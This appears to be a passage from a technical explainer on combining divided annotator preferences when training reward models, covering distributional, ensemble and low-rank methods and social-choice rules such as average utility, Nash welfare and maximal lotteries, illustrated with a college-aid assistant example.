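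In Anthropic's public data, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version of the measure, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with fixed steps gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, so they detected the mixture of instructions without any information about which comparison came from which set. But the same helpfulness data scored 0.89 under one version and 0.63 under the other, so the measure is useful for comparing datasets under the same version, but no particular value of $r^2$ marks too much hidden context.

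The variances can also change which response scores highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick assistants into causing harm, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful response. They then scored responses by the 1% quantile of the estimated distribution instead of its mean. This penalises responses that divide annotators. The models in this table were trained on the combined data.

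| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed steps, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed steps, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from scoring by the quantile, since both versions did worse than standard training when they scored by the mean. The experiment tested reward models from 2023, not assistants trained with them.

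The estimated variances are less reliable for single responses than for a whole dataset. In the college-aid data, the method can fit all three win probabilities of 0.8 almost exactly by giving "omit" a variance of 1 and a mean 0.84 above the other two responses, whose variances are close to zero. It fits equally well if the full explanation has the large variance instead. In the actual pool, both responses are divisive. Either solution has an $r^2$ of about 0.32, not far from the 0.41 that the true values give, but the method could identify either response as the divisive one. A dataset with many responses constrains the variances better, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Even then, the method treats each response separately, so it cannot show whether the same people like two divisive responses.

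### Pairwise-calibrated ensembles

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with an ensemble, a set of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Each reward votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's predicted win probability is the total weight of the rewards that prefer $a$:

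$$\hat p(a \succ b) = \sum_j \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}[r_j(a) > r_j(b)]$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this figure matches the fraction of annotators who prefer $a$. The error is the average squared difference between the two. The developer needs several annotators per comparison to measure those fractions, but does not need to know who they were.

Perfect calibration is computationally hard to achieve, even with one prompt and exact win probabilities. Approximate calibration needs few rewards: Halpern and colleagues prove that the number required for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. They build the ensemble one reward at a time:

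1. Train the first reward so that $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ is close to the observed fraction, using squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the observed fraction.
3. Train a new reward on these remaining errors in the same way, leaving the earlier rewards unchanged.
4. Refit all the weights to minimise the squared error, and stop when the error on validation data no longer falls.

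For the college-aid data, the first reward ranks "omit" first and the full explanation last, so the ensemble predicts 100% where the correct figure is 80%. The remaining error pushes the second reward towards the opposite ranking, and refitting the weights gives 0.8 and 0.2. Population 2 from the previous section would produce the same ensemble, so this result doesn't show that the method has discovered the two income groups, even though it appears to. Halpern and colleagues try only to match the fractions, not to recover the true groups.

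They trained ensembles of eight rewards, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, on four datasets averaging 3.5 to 10 annotators per comparison. (In one dataset the "annotators" were other reward models.) They compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward, which always matches the majority's choice. On prompts left out of training, two to four rewards had a lower error than this single reward on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at about six.

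The limit for a reward that can only predict unanimous votes is easy to beat where annotators are closely divided. A reward and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predict 50% for every pair, which is closer to the true split than a unanimous vote whenever the majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in one dataset and 74% in another. The result is more impressive for a set of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%. A reward model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry also predicts fractions between 0 and 1, so it would be a more demanding comparison.

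Halpern and colleagues also want to keep extreme views out of the ensemble. They measure how often a reward disagrees with a randomly drawn annotator, and prove that removing the rewards that disagree most has a limited effect on calibration. In the college-aid pool, the high-income ranking disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time and the low-income ranking 80% of the time. A rule that removed any reward with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would therefore remove the low-income view. A high disagreement rate shows that a view is uncommon, not that it is harmful, so a developer should read what a reward prefers before deleting it.

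### Low-rank reward models

A mixture puts each person in one group, whereas *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) allows people to fall between groups. It learns $B$ reward components that everyone shares, $R(x,a) = (R_1, \dots, R_B)$, and gives annotator $i$ non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The annotator's reward is the weighted sum $w_i \cdot R(x,a)$. The model compresses the large table of every person's reward for every response into a few components.

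If the two components were the two columns of values in the college-aid example, someone who weighted them equally would value "omit" at 0.5, the brief mention at 0.7 and the full explanation at 0.5. This person would rank the brief mention first, which neither income group does.

Training fits the components and the weights together. With $\mathcal{D}_i$ for annotator $i$'s comparisons and $a$ for the winner of each, the developer minimises

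$$\sum_i \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|} \sum_{(x,a,b) \in \mathcal{D}_i} -\log \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (R(x,a) - R(x,b))\big)$$

Dividing by the number of comparisons makes every annotator count equally. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues froze an existing reward model and trained a single linear layer that turns its internal representation of 4,096 numbers into the $B$ components. For a new annotator, the developer keeps the components fixed and minimises the same loss over that person's weights alone, which needs far less data than training a new reward model.

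Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single Bradley–Terry reward and two other personalised methods. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a network to turn a person's past choices into a code that the reward model takes as input, and PAL describes people by their position among a few prototypes. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data. Each of these people first supplied 9 comparisons in PersonalLLM, 50 in the Reddit data or about 4 in PRISM.

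| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated people) | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

The simulated people suit LoRe unusually well, because their preferences were weighted sums of ten existing reward models. On the Reddit data, from 40 real workers, LoRe beat a single reward by 2.4 points when each of the 20 workers in training supplied 150 comparisons, and by 6.2 points when each supplied 100. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four choices per person. Giving every new annotator the same average weights would be a useful check. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would have little to do with individual preferences.

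The components are not groups, and different sets of components can describe the same people. Because the weights must be positive, the model also can't represent someone who holds the exact opposite of a view unless another component represents that opposite view. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops this restriction so that one person can value what another dislikes.

The published experiments don't show which of these four methods is best, because they measure different things: accuracy for the best-matched assistant, resistance to harmful responses, error in predicted fractions, and accuracy for new people. A company's available records narrow the choice more than these results do. Without annotator codes, it cannot fit a mixture or a low-rank model, and with only one annotator per comparison, it has no fractions to calibrate to.

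### From the annotator pool to the target population

All four methods describe the annotator pool. When the company grouped annotators by income, it could look up its users' incomes and reweight the judgements to match. It can't do this with an inferred group such as "group 2", because the group exists only in the company's model and no census records how many people belong to it.

This becomes a practical problem in Freedman's work. She uses a low-rank model to build a "jury" of individual reward models, which vote on candidate responses. In her demonstration, simulated annotators held moral views from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and the make-up of the jury could change the outcome substantially. She drew jurors at random, with equal numbers from each century, and left open how to make a jury representative.

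The company could estimate the missing shares by asking a random sample of its users to make a few of the same comparisons. With a mixture model, it would keep the rewards fixed and repeat only the updates for $\gamma$ and $\eta$ on the new sample. With an ensemble, it would refit the weights $\alpha$, and with a low-rank model it would fit each sampled user's weights and average them. Distributional preference learning has no shares to update, so the company would have to retrain it on users' choices.

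The sample can be small because it is used only to estimate the share of users in each group, while the rewards are estimated from the larger pool. If three comparisons are enough to place each person in one of two groups, 200 users give a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points for each share. This works only if the users hold the same kinds of views as the annotators, in different proportions. The model has no reward for a view that no annotator held. The company can look for users with such views by checking whether any of the fitted groups predicts each user's choices well.

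Another option is to predict group membership from characteristics that a census records, and then apply the census figures. If 90% of low-income annotators belong to group 2, the company could assume that 90% of low-income users do too. This brings back the problem of selection within each demographic group.

### Testing the groups

A mixture model returns $K$ groups whether or not the population has any. One way to test whether the groups are real is to split the annotators into two random halves, fit the model separately to each half, and use both models to classify a third set of people. The numbering of groups is arbitrary, so the developer first matches the groups across the two models by their rewards. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because if there are two groups and both models put 80% of people in group 1, they would agree 68% of the time even if their classifications were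 unrelated. The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between two groupings, corrects for chance agreement.

Groups that reappear when the model is refitted should also help to predict new people's choices. Results for annotators in the training data are a poor guide to this. On PRISM, PAL predicted 70.8% of those annotators' choices, almost the same as LoRe, but it did worse than a single reward for new annotators. The developer should also test the groups across topics. If groups found from questions about aid do not help to predict the same people's choices about essay feedback, the groups describe a disagreement about aid rather than two kinds of user.

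A group of careless annotators can pass some of these tests. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose "omit" over the full explanation and 40% click at random. "Omit" would be chosen 80% of the time, and a mixture model with enough comparisons per person would find a stable second group with a 40% share. Giving that group more weight would only add noise.

Asking annotators the same question twice helps to expose this. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* compares how often two different annotators disagree about a pair with how often one annotator gives two different answers to it, and proves that lasting differences between people account for exactly the gap between these rates. The table applies this result to three pools in which "omit" wins 80% of comparisons.

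| Pool | Two people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two income groups with firm preferences | 32% | 0% | 32 points |
| Everyone chooses "omit" 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
| 60% always choose "omit", 40% click at random | 32% | 20% | 12 points |

The gap in the last row is not zero, because carelessness is itself a lasting difference between people. The developer should therefore calculate how often annotators in each inferred group contradict themselves, which would be 50% of the time in the careless group. The proof assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are independent, and the paper tests it only on artificial data.

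A developer can also add to the mixture a group whose members choose each response with probability one half. Suppose members of the real groups follow their group's preference 90% of the time. Choosing the full explanation in exactly 5 of 10 comparisons is then about 165 times more likely for someone clicking at random than for a member of either real group. The model will also assign people who have no preference between these responses to the extra group, so being in it doesn't prove carelessness.

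An annotator can give poor answers consistently. The full explanation is usually the longest of the three responses, so an annotator who always picks the longer text would look like a low-income user and would give the same answers when asked again. The company could find these annotators by including pairs in which the longer response omits the grant.

Annotators may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Annotators who share a reading would form stable groups that predict new choices well, even if everyone wants the same things from an assistant. Repeating the questions would not reveal the misunderstanding, but asking a few people in each group to explain their choices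 might. The remedy is to clarify the instructions rather than change the groups' weights.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' errors leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out. An effect this large is a reason to take careless answers seriously, but it also makes filtering risky. People with mild preferences contradict themselves more often than people with strong ones, and people working in a second language may do so too. If either group is more common among low-income annotators, a consistency filter would remove some of the people the company was trying to find. A safer check uses questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's values, such as a choice between a readable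 response and a scrambled one.

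## Choosing the rule that combines the groups

Suppose the college-aid company now knows its users' income split and has a separate reward for each income group, matching the values in the original table. Each response still has two scores, and the company must choose how to combine them to train a single assistant. Weighting the comparisons still involves this choice, because weighted Bradley–Terry training combines the groups by Borda score. The main alternatives are average utility, Nash welfare and maximal lotteries, and each requires different information about individuals.

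### Average utility

If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the target population and values response $a$ at $u_g(a)$, average utility is

$$U(a) = \sum_g q_g\, u_g(a)$$

For the company, this is $h$ for "omit", $0.6 + 0.2h$ for the brief mention and $1 - h$ for the full explanation. As before, the brief mention is best when $h$ is between one third and three quarters, "omit" is best above that range, and the full explanation is best below it.

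A developer applies the rule by averaging the groups' rewards and training the assistant on the result. Shirali and colleagues suggest doing this without reinforcement learning, by using the average reward to relabel a preference dataset and then running DPO on the new labels. If the developer weights the comparisons instead, this averages the groups' win probabilities, which discards how much each group gains or loses.

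The strength of people's preferences matters most when a minority has far more at stake than the majority. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone values one response at 0.5. A second response is worth 1 to 90% of people, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. With Bradley–Terry noise, the second response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average utility is −0.1.

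The rule uses only differences in value, but they must be on a scale that all groups share. When the assistant mentions the grant briefly, a low-income user gains 0.6 and a high-income user loses 0.2, and the company has to know that the gain is three times as large as the loss.

### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' values instead of adding them. It takes its name from John Nash's theory of bargaining. For a policy $\pi$ that gives group $g$ an average value of $u_g(\pi)$, it is

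$$N(\pi) = \prod_g u_g(\pi)^{q_g}$$

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' utilities, so one low utility lowers the whole product, and the rule favours policies that leave nobody badly off. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have an average utility of 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

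If the college-aid assistant must always give the same response, Nash welfare selects the brief mention at every income split, because each of the other responses is worth nothing to one of the groups. A small minority could therefore veto a response that almost everyone wants. Allowing the policy to vary its responses reduces this veto power. The best such policy gives only the brief mention when $h$ is between 40% and 80%. Above 80%, it mixes in "omit" and mentions the grant with probability $5(1-h)$, or half the time at $h = 0.9$. Below 40%, it mixes the brief mention with the full explanation.

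A developer can train towards the policy that maximizes Nash welfare by training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards and updating the weights as the policy changes. Group $g$ gets weight $q_g / u_g(\pi)$, which rises when the current policy $\pi$ serves that group badly. Nash welfare does not need the groups' rewards to share a common scale, because doubling all of one group's values multiplies every policy's score by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But it needs a zero point for each group, which comparisons do not provide.

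### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other response or distribution. It depends only on the win probabilities in the target population, so a developer who knows each group's share of that population can compute it by weighting the groups' win probabilities, without knowing how much anyone values each response. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically.

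If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that response. For the college-aid company, this means "omit" whenever $h$ is above 50% and the full explanation whenever it is below. The lottery mixes responses when majorities run in a circle. Suppose the users held three rankings:

| Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | Omit, brief, full |
| 35% | Brief, full, omit |
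| 25% | Full, omit, brief |

The last group wants a proper explanation or none at all. "Omit" now beats the brief mention 65% of the time, the brief mention beats the full explanation 75% of the time, and the full explanation beats "omit" 60% of the time. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. The probabilities are therefore 50% for omitting the grant, 20% for mentioning it briefly and 30% for explaining it in full. The brief mention has the highest Borda score, 0.55, but the lowest probability in the lottery.

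Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to training. (The "Nash" here refers to his work on equilibrium in games, not to Nash welfare.) The developer trains a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, so it doesn't have to fit a cycle into a single score per response. The target is the policy whose worst result against any rival policy is best:

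$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In practice, the assistant trains against opponents generated from its own versions, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

At some income splits, the rules lead the company to quite different assistants:

| Rule | 20% high-income | 45% | 60% | 90% | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Full | Brief | Brief | Omit | Gains and losses on a scale shared by all groups |
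| Nash welfare | Half full, half brief | Brief | Brief | Half omit, half brief | Each group's values above a zero point |
| Borda score | Full | Full | Omit | Omit | Win probabilities and the mixture of opponents |
| Maximal lottery | Full | Full | Omit | Omit | Win probabilities |

The two rules that use only win probabilities switch from one extreme to the other when the income split crosses 50%, so a change of one percentage point there reverses the assistant's behaviour. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found a similar weakness when using these lotteries to choose between language models. The lotteries were very sensitive to disagreement and could favour models that did badly for particular groups of users.

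### The argument for averaging

Shirali and colleagues argue that averaging is the natural way to combine several groups' rewards into one. They start from the fact that comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to a constant. If the company added 1 to the low-income value of all three responses, low-income users would make the same choices. Adding a constant to any group's rewards should therefore not change how a well-defined rule ranks the responses.

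Average utility passes this test because the extra 1 raises every response's average by the same amount, $1-h$. Nash welfare fails because the brief mention was the best single response at every income split before the addition, but "omit" overtakes it afterwards when $h$ is above about 68%. The max-min rule, which picks the response whose worst result across groups is best, fails for the same reason.

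The general proof takes only a few steps. Write $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ for the lists of all the groups' rewards for two responses, and $f$ for the function that combines a list into one reward. Shirali and colleagues require the gap between the two combined rewards to stay the same whatever constants the developer adds to the groups' rewards. The gap can then depend only on the differences between the two lists:

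$$f(\mathbf{s}) - f(\mathbf{r}) = \psi(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{r})$$

Setting $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{0}$ shows that $f$ equals a constant plus $\psi$, and substituting this back gives $\psi(\mathbf{s}) = \psi(\mathbf{r}) + \psi(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{r})$. If $f$ is continuous, $\psi$ must be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so the combined reward must be that sum plus a constant (an affine function).

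The proof requires slightly more than a stable ranking. For example, the cube of the average reward ranks responses in the same order as the average but is not affine. However, an assistant's policy depends on the gaps between rewards, so a developer who wants the same assistant regardless of the constants needs those gaps to stay fixed.

A more important limitation is that the proof covers only rules that score a response using the groups' rewards for that response alone. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Borda score passes the consistency test but falls outside the proof, because it also uses the rewards of other responses. They attribute the Borda rule's problems to that dependence. But a developer willing to accept some dependence on other responses has options besides weighted sums.

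The argument also depends on the groups' rewards sharing a scale. The Bradley–Terry model measures rewards in units of the random error in people's judgements, so a group that chooses less consistently appears to care less. Suppose low-income annotators made errors twice as large as everyone else's, perhaps because they were working in a second language. Their estimated values would halve to 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and the threshold above which "omit" has the highest average utility would fall from 75% to 60%, although nobody's interests had changed.

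If annotators make no errors, their choices give no scale for utility. The college-aid annotators would make the same choices if low-income users valued the brief mention at 0.1 instead of 0.6, but at $h = 0.6$ the brief mention's average utility would then fall below that of "omit". So without errors, average utility fails the same kind of test that rules out Nash welfare.

Economists have long disputed whether anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Some argue that choices show only what each person prefers, and that no observation could establish that one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Others argue that people make rough comparisons all the time, and that a student who misses out on a grant has clearly lost more than a reader who had to skip a sentence. The second view is convincing for the college-aid case, but it relies on knowledge about students'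 lives that the company can't get from a reward model's estimates.

An older argument for weighted sums does not depend on unknown constants. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all rank gambles according to expected-utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Neither his theorem nor Shirali and colleagues' theorem determines the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally, arguing that unequal treatment would need a strong justification.

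### The egalitarian reply

When 80% of users are high-income, the company maximizes average utility by omitting the grant, which leaves every low-income user with a value of zero. An egalitarian would say that this rule leaves out something important, since the brief mention would be only a small loss to high-income users and would help the worst-off users a lot. The proof shows that comparisons can't support a rule that depends on how well off people are, but this doesn't answer the objection, because an egalitarian can reply that the company should find out how well off they are.

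One way to do this is to choose a reference response and measure each group's gain over it, which cancels the unknown constants. Nash welfare then has a zero point, but the choice of reference can determine the outcome. If the reference is "omit", both other responses make high-income users worse off, so neither benefits both groups and the company has to keep omitting the grant. If the reference is an answer that nobody likes, both groups can gain and a compromise becomes possible.

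A simpler option is to give disadvantaged users extra weight. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might prefer this, and call the choice of rule "inherently a social and policy question rather than purely a technical one". At $h = 0.8$, counting each low-income user twice puts the brief mention ahead of "omit" by 0.88 to 0.80. This rule is still a weighted sum, so it passes the consistency test. However, the extra weight depends on a user's group rather than on the harm to them, so low-income users would count double even on questions where the assistant already served them better than anyone else.

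The company could also keep average utility as its objective and limit how badly any group can do. If low-income users must receive an average value of at least 0.3, the best policy at $h = 0.8$ omits the grant half the time and mentions it briefly the other half. Average utility falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats utilitarian and "harm-bounded" alignment as optimisation problems over the same set, so a developer may not need a separate method for each. A minimum of 0.3 assumes that utility has a meaningful zero point. The company could avoid this assumption by limiting how far each group falls short of its favourite response, since that depends only on differences in utility.

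### How much average utility a rule can lose

A developer who wants to maximise average utility but has only anonymous comparisons can ask how badly a rule might do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy that the rule produces:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi'} U(\pi')}{U(\pi)}$$

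A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in some population the rule achieves only half of what was possible. As in the worst-case bound described earlier, values lie between 0 and 1, each person makes one comparison, and a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(a)-u(b)))$, so a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. The number of people is unlimited.

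Under these conditions, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses, which is close to $\eta/2$ unless $\eta$ is small. To see why, take $\eta = 10$ and suppose that 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50:50. The special response has about five times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it, so a rule can do no better than guess.

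This happens because the logistic curve is steepest near zero. A preference of 0.01 shifts a person's choice probability by 2.5 percentage points, while a preference a hundred times as strong shifts it by only 50 points. Many slight preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones.

Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. Let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$. For any two values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

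$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right)$$

The policy $\pi$ from Nash learning by definition wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over the population gives $0 \le \tfrac14 U(\pi) - \ell\, U(\pi^*)$. The ratio $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi)$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, the same as the limit above.

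Ordinary Bradley–Terry training without the penalty for moving away from the starting model picks the Borda winner. That response may lose a direct comparison with the best one, so the proof compares each with an average opponent and uses the inequality twice. The resulting guarantee is the square of the one for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues also show that the worst case for Borda is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, so the true worst case is between about $\eta$ and the order of $\eta^2$.

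| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for unregularised Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people's choices are fairly noisy, both methods have good guarantees and neither is much better than the other. The difference becomes large only when people almost never choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1.

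Bradley–Terry training does much worse relative to Nash learning when there is a limit on how far the assistant can move from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, where the starting model almost never produces the third but nearly all comparisons involve it. The assistant can only choose between the first two, but their rewards mostly reflect how they fared against the third. The distortion from Bradley–Terry training can then grow exponentially with $\eta$, whereas Nash learning keeps its original guarantee. The example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model produces. A developer can reduce the mismatch by sampling comparisons from the starting model, though how bad the distortion can get without a mismatch is an open question.

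### Worst cases and ordinary data

These bounds describe the worst case, which requires precisely balanced groups. The college-aid annotators never make errors, so $\eta$ is effectively infinite and the bounds provide no guarantee. Even so, the loss from using the Borda score or a maximal lottery is modest in this example. It is greatest when $h$ is just above or below 50%, where the chosen response has an average utility of 0.5 and the brief mention has 0.7, a ratio of 1.4. When $h$ is above 75% or below one third, both rules choose the response with the highest average utility.

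Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the loss shrinks when people's favourites coincide. Let $D$ be the worst-case distortion from the table. With unlimited data, a policy that no other policy beats on average loses at most

$$(D - 1)\left(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a u(a)\big] - U(\pi^*)\right)$$

of average utility. The second factor is the gap between giving everyone their own favourite and giving everyone the best single policy. It is zero if everyone has the same favourite, even if they disagree about everything else. For the college-aid users at $h = 0.6$ it is $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$, so this bound is most useful within each income group.

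They also measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used the remaining ratings to calculate how much average utility each method lost. For the group it served worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, well above 1 but not catastrophic. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's responses, and the result is weak evidence of how distortion would change with thousands of candidates.

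Their own method reduced the figure to 1.08 by giving different groups different mixtures of responses. This changes the problem, because an assistant that knows each user's group does not need a single policy for everyone. Whatever the income split, the college-aid company could reach an average utility of 1 by omitting the grant for high-income users and explaining it in full to low-income users. But it would have to know each user's income, and a low-income student it misclassified would not hear about the grant.

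A rule with low distortion can also be unfair. At $h = 0.8$, "omit" has the highest average utility, so a rule that chooses it has a ratio of 1 even though low-income users get nothing.

### Changing the loss

A developer can change the voting rule without leaving the reward-model framework, by changing the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses for two classical rules. One is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. The other is the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap $r(a) - r(b)$, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator chose $a$ and −1 if the annotator chose $b$. The losses are

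$$L_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\Delta}{\tau}\right), \qquad L_{\text{Copeland}} = -y \tanh\!\left(\kappa\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right) - \tfrac12\right]\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

where $\tau$ and $\kappa$ control how steep the curves are and $\lambda$ limits the size of the gaps.

The Bradley–Terry loss for a wrong prediction keeps growing as the reward gap grows. The Kemeny loss never exceeds 1, so when $\tau$ is small it counts the comparisons that the rewards contradict. For the three rankings that formed a cycle, the order "omit, brief, full" contradicts 40% of comparisons, fewer than any other order. Training with the Kemeny loss would therefore rank "omit" first, while Bradley–Terry training on the same data would rank the brief mention first.

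The Copeland loss matches the rule it is named after less closely. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss ranks the majority's preferred response higher. With several responses, however, the average loss weights each pair by its majority margin, whereas the Copeland rule counts a narrow win the same as a large one. When the curve is steep and $\lambda$ is small, the loss has the same target as the Kemeny rule. A developer who wants the Copeland rule can get it more directly by training the ordinary loss on majority-vote labels.

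Both new losses are harder to train with. If the reward model wrongly scores one response 5 points above another, the Bradley–Terry loss has a slope of 0.99, so training corrects the mistake quickly. At $\tau = 1$, the Kemeny loss has a slope of only 0.007, so an early mistake could persist. The Kemeny loss also has no finite minimum for a pair with an 80:20 split, because a larger gap always lowers it. It therefore needs a penalty on large rewards, and the strength of that penalty would help determine how often the assistant omits the grant.

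An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, learning a separate score for each option instead of training a language model. When the data mixed several kinds of preference, Bradley–Terry training often missed an option that beat every other by majority, while the Kemeny loss always found it. These tests confirm the theory in small cases but don't show whether a large reward model would train reliably.

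Reweighting the comparisons can also change the rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that it respects unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities. The reweighting keeps the familiar loss and its strong corrections, so it may be easier to adopt.

### Comparisons on language models

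Shirali and colleagues tested average utility by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on data labelled by their three simulated types of user. Besides the reward-model experiment described earlier, they trained assistants directly with DPO. Assistants trained with ordinary DPO ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true average reward 67.4% of the time. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 71.7%.

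The improvement required extra labels, which these percentages don't account for. To build the second dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew labels from the three simulated types until all three agreed. Annotators with firm preferences might never agree, and even noisy annotators would have to judge many pairs several times. Part of the gain may therefore come from collecting more labels and knowing which type supplied each one, so it is hard to tell how much changing the rule would achieve by itself.

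Khalaf and colleagues used large preference datasets to select among existing language models rather than to train one. They modified maximal lotteries to protect against bad results for some annotators. The modified lotteries gave more reliable win rates across annotators and identified a stable set of top models. Brodkey and colleagues also ran a small study on text, with six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

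None of these experiments trained the same language model under average utility, Nash welfare and a maximal lottery and then asked real members of each group to judge the results. The college-aid company could run a small version of this test before committing to a rule. It would score responses to a few thousand prompts under each rule, keep the prompts where the top-scoring response differs between rules, and ask users from both income groups to rate those responses. If the top response is almost always the same, the company can use whichever rule is easiest to train.

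## Representing uncertainty about group shares

Each of these rules assumes the users' income split is known. The college-aid company may have only a rough estimate, for example that 60% of its users are high-income, give or take 15 points. It needs to describe that uncertainty in a way that shows whether it could change which response the assistant should give.

### What a single variance can hide

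A reward model's variance for "omit" might be high because users disagree about it, because the company has too few comparisons, or because nobody knows how many users hold each view. More comparisons reduce the estimation error, but they don't remove the disagreement or show how many users hold each view, which requires other data, such as a survey.

"Omit" is worth 1 to high-income users and 0 to low-income users. If the company is certain that the share of high-income users, $h$, is 0.6, the variance of the value of "Omit" to a randomly drawn user is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose the company instead thinks that $h$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The variance is still 0.24, but disagreement between users now contributes 0.15 on average, and uncertainty about $h$ contributes the other 0.09. The total variance therefore can't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty about $h$.

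Some methods separate disagreement from estimation error. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several annotations of each comparison as direct evidence of disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both the spread across an ensemble of value estimates, which reflects limited data, and the spread across annotators. It assumes that these spreads limit how wrong the reward can be, which fails if the annotators are unrepresentative. If every college-aid annotator were high-income, the annotators and the ensemble would all agree, but the reward would be wrong for every low-income user.

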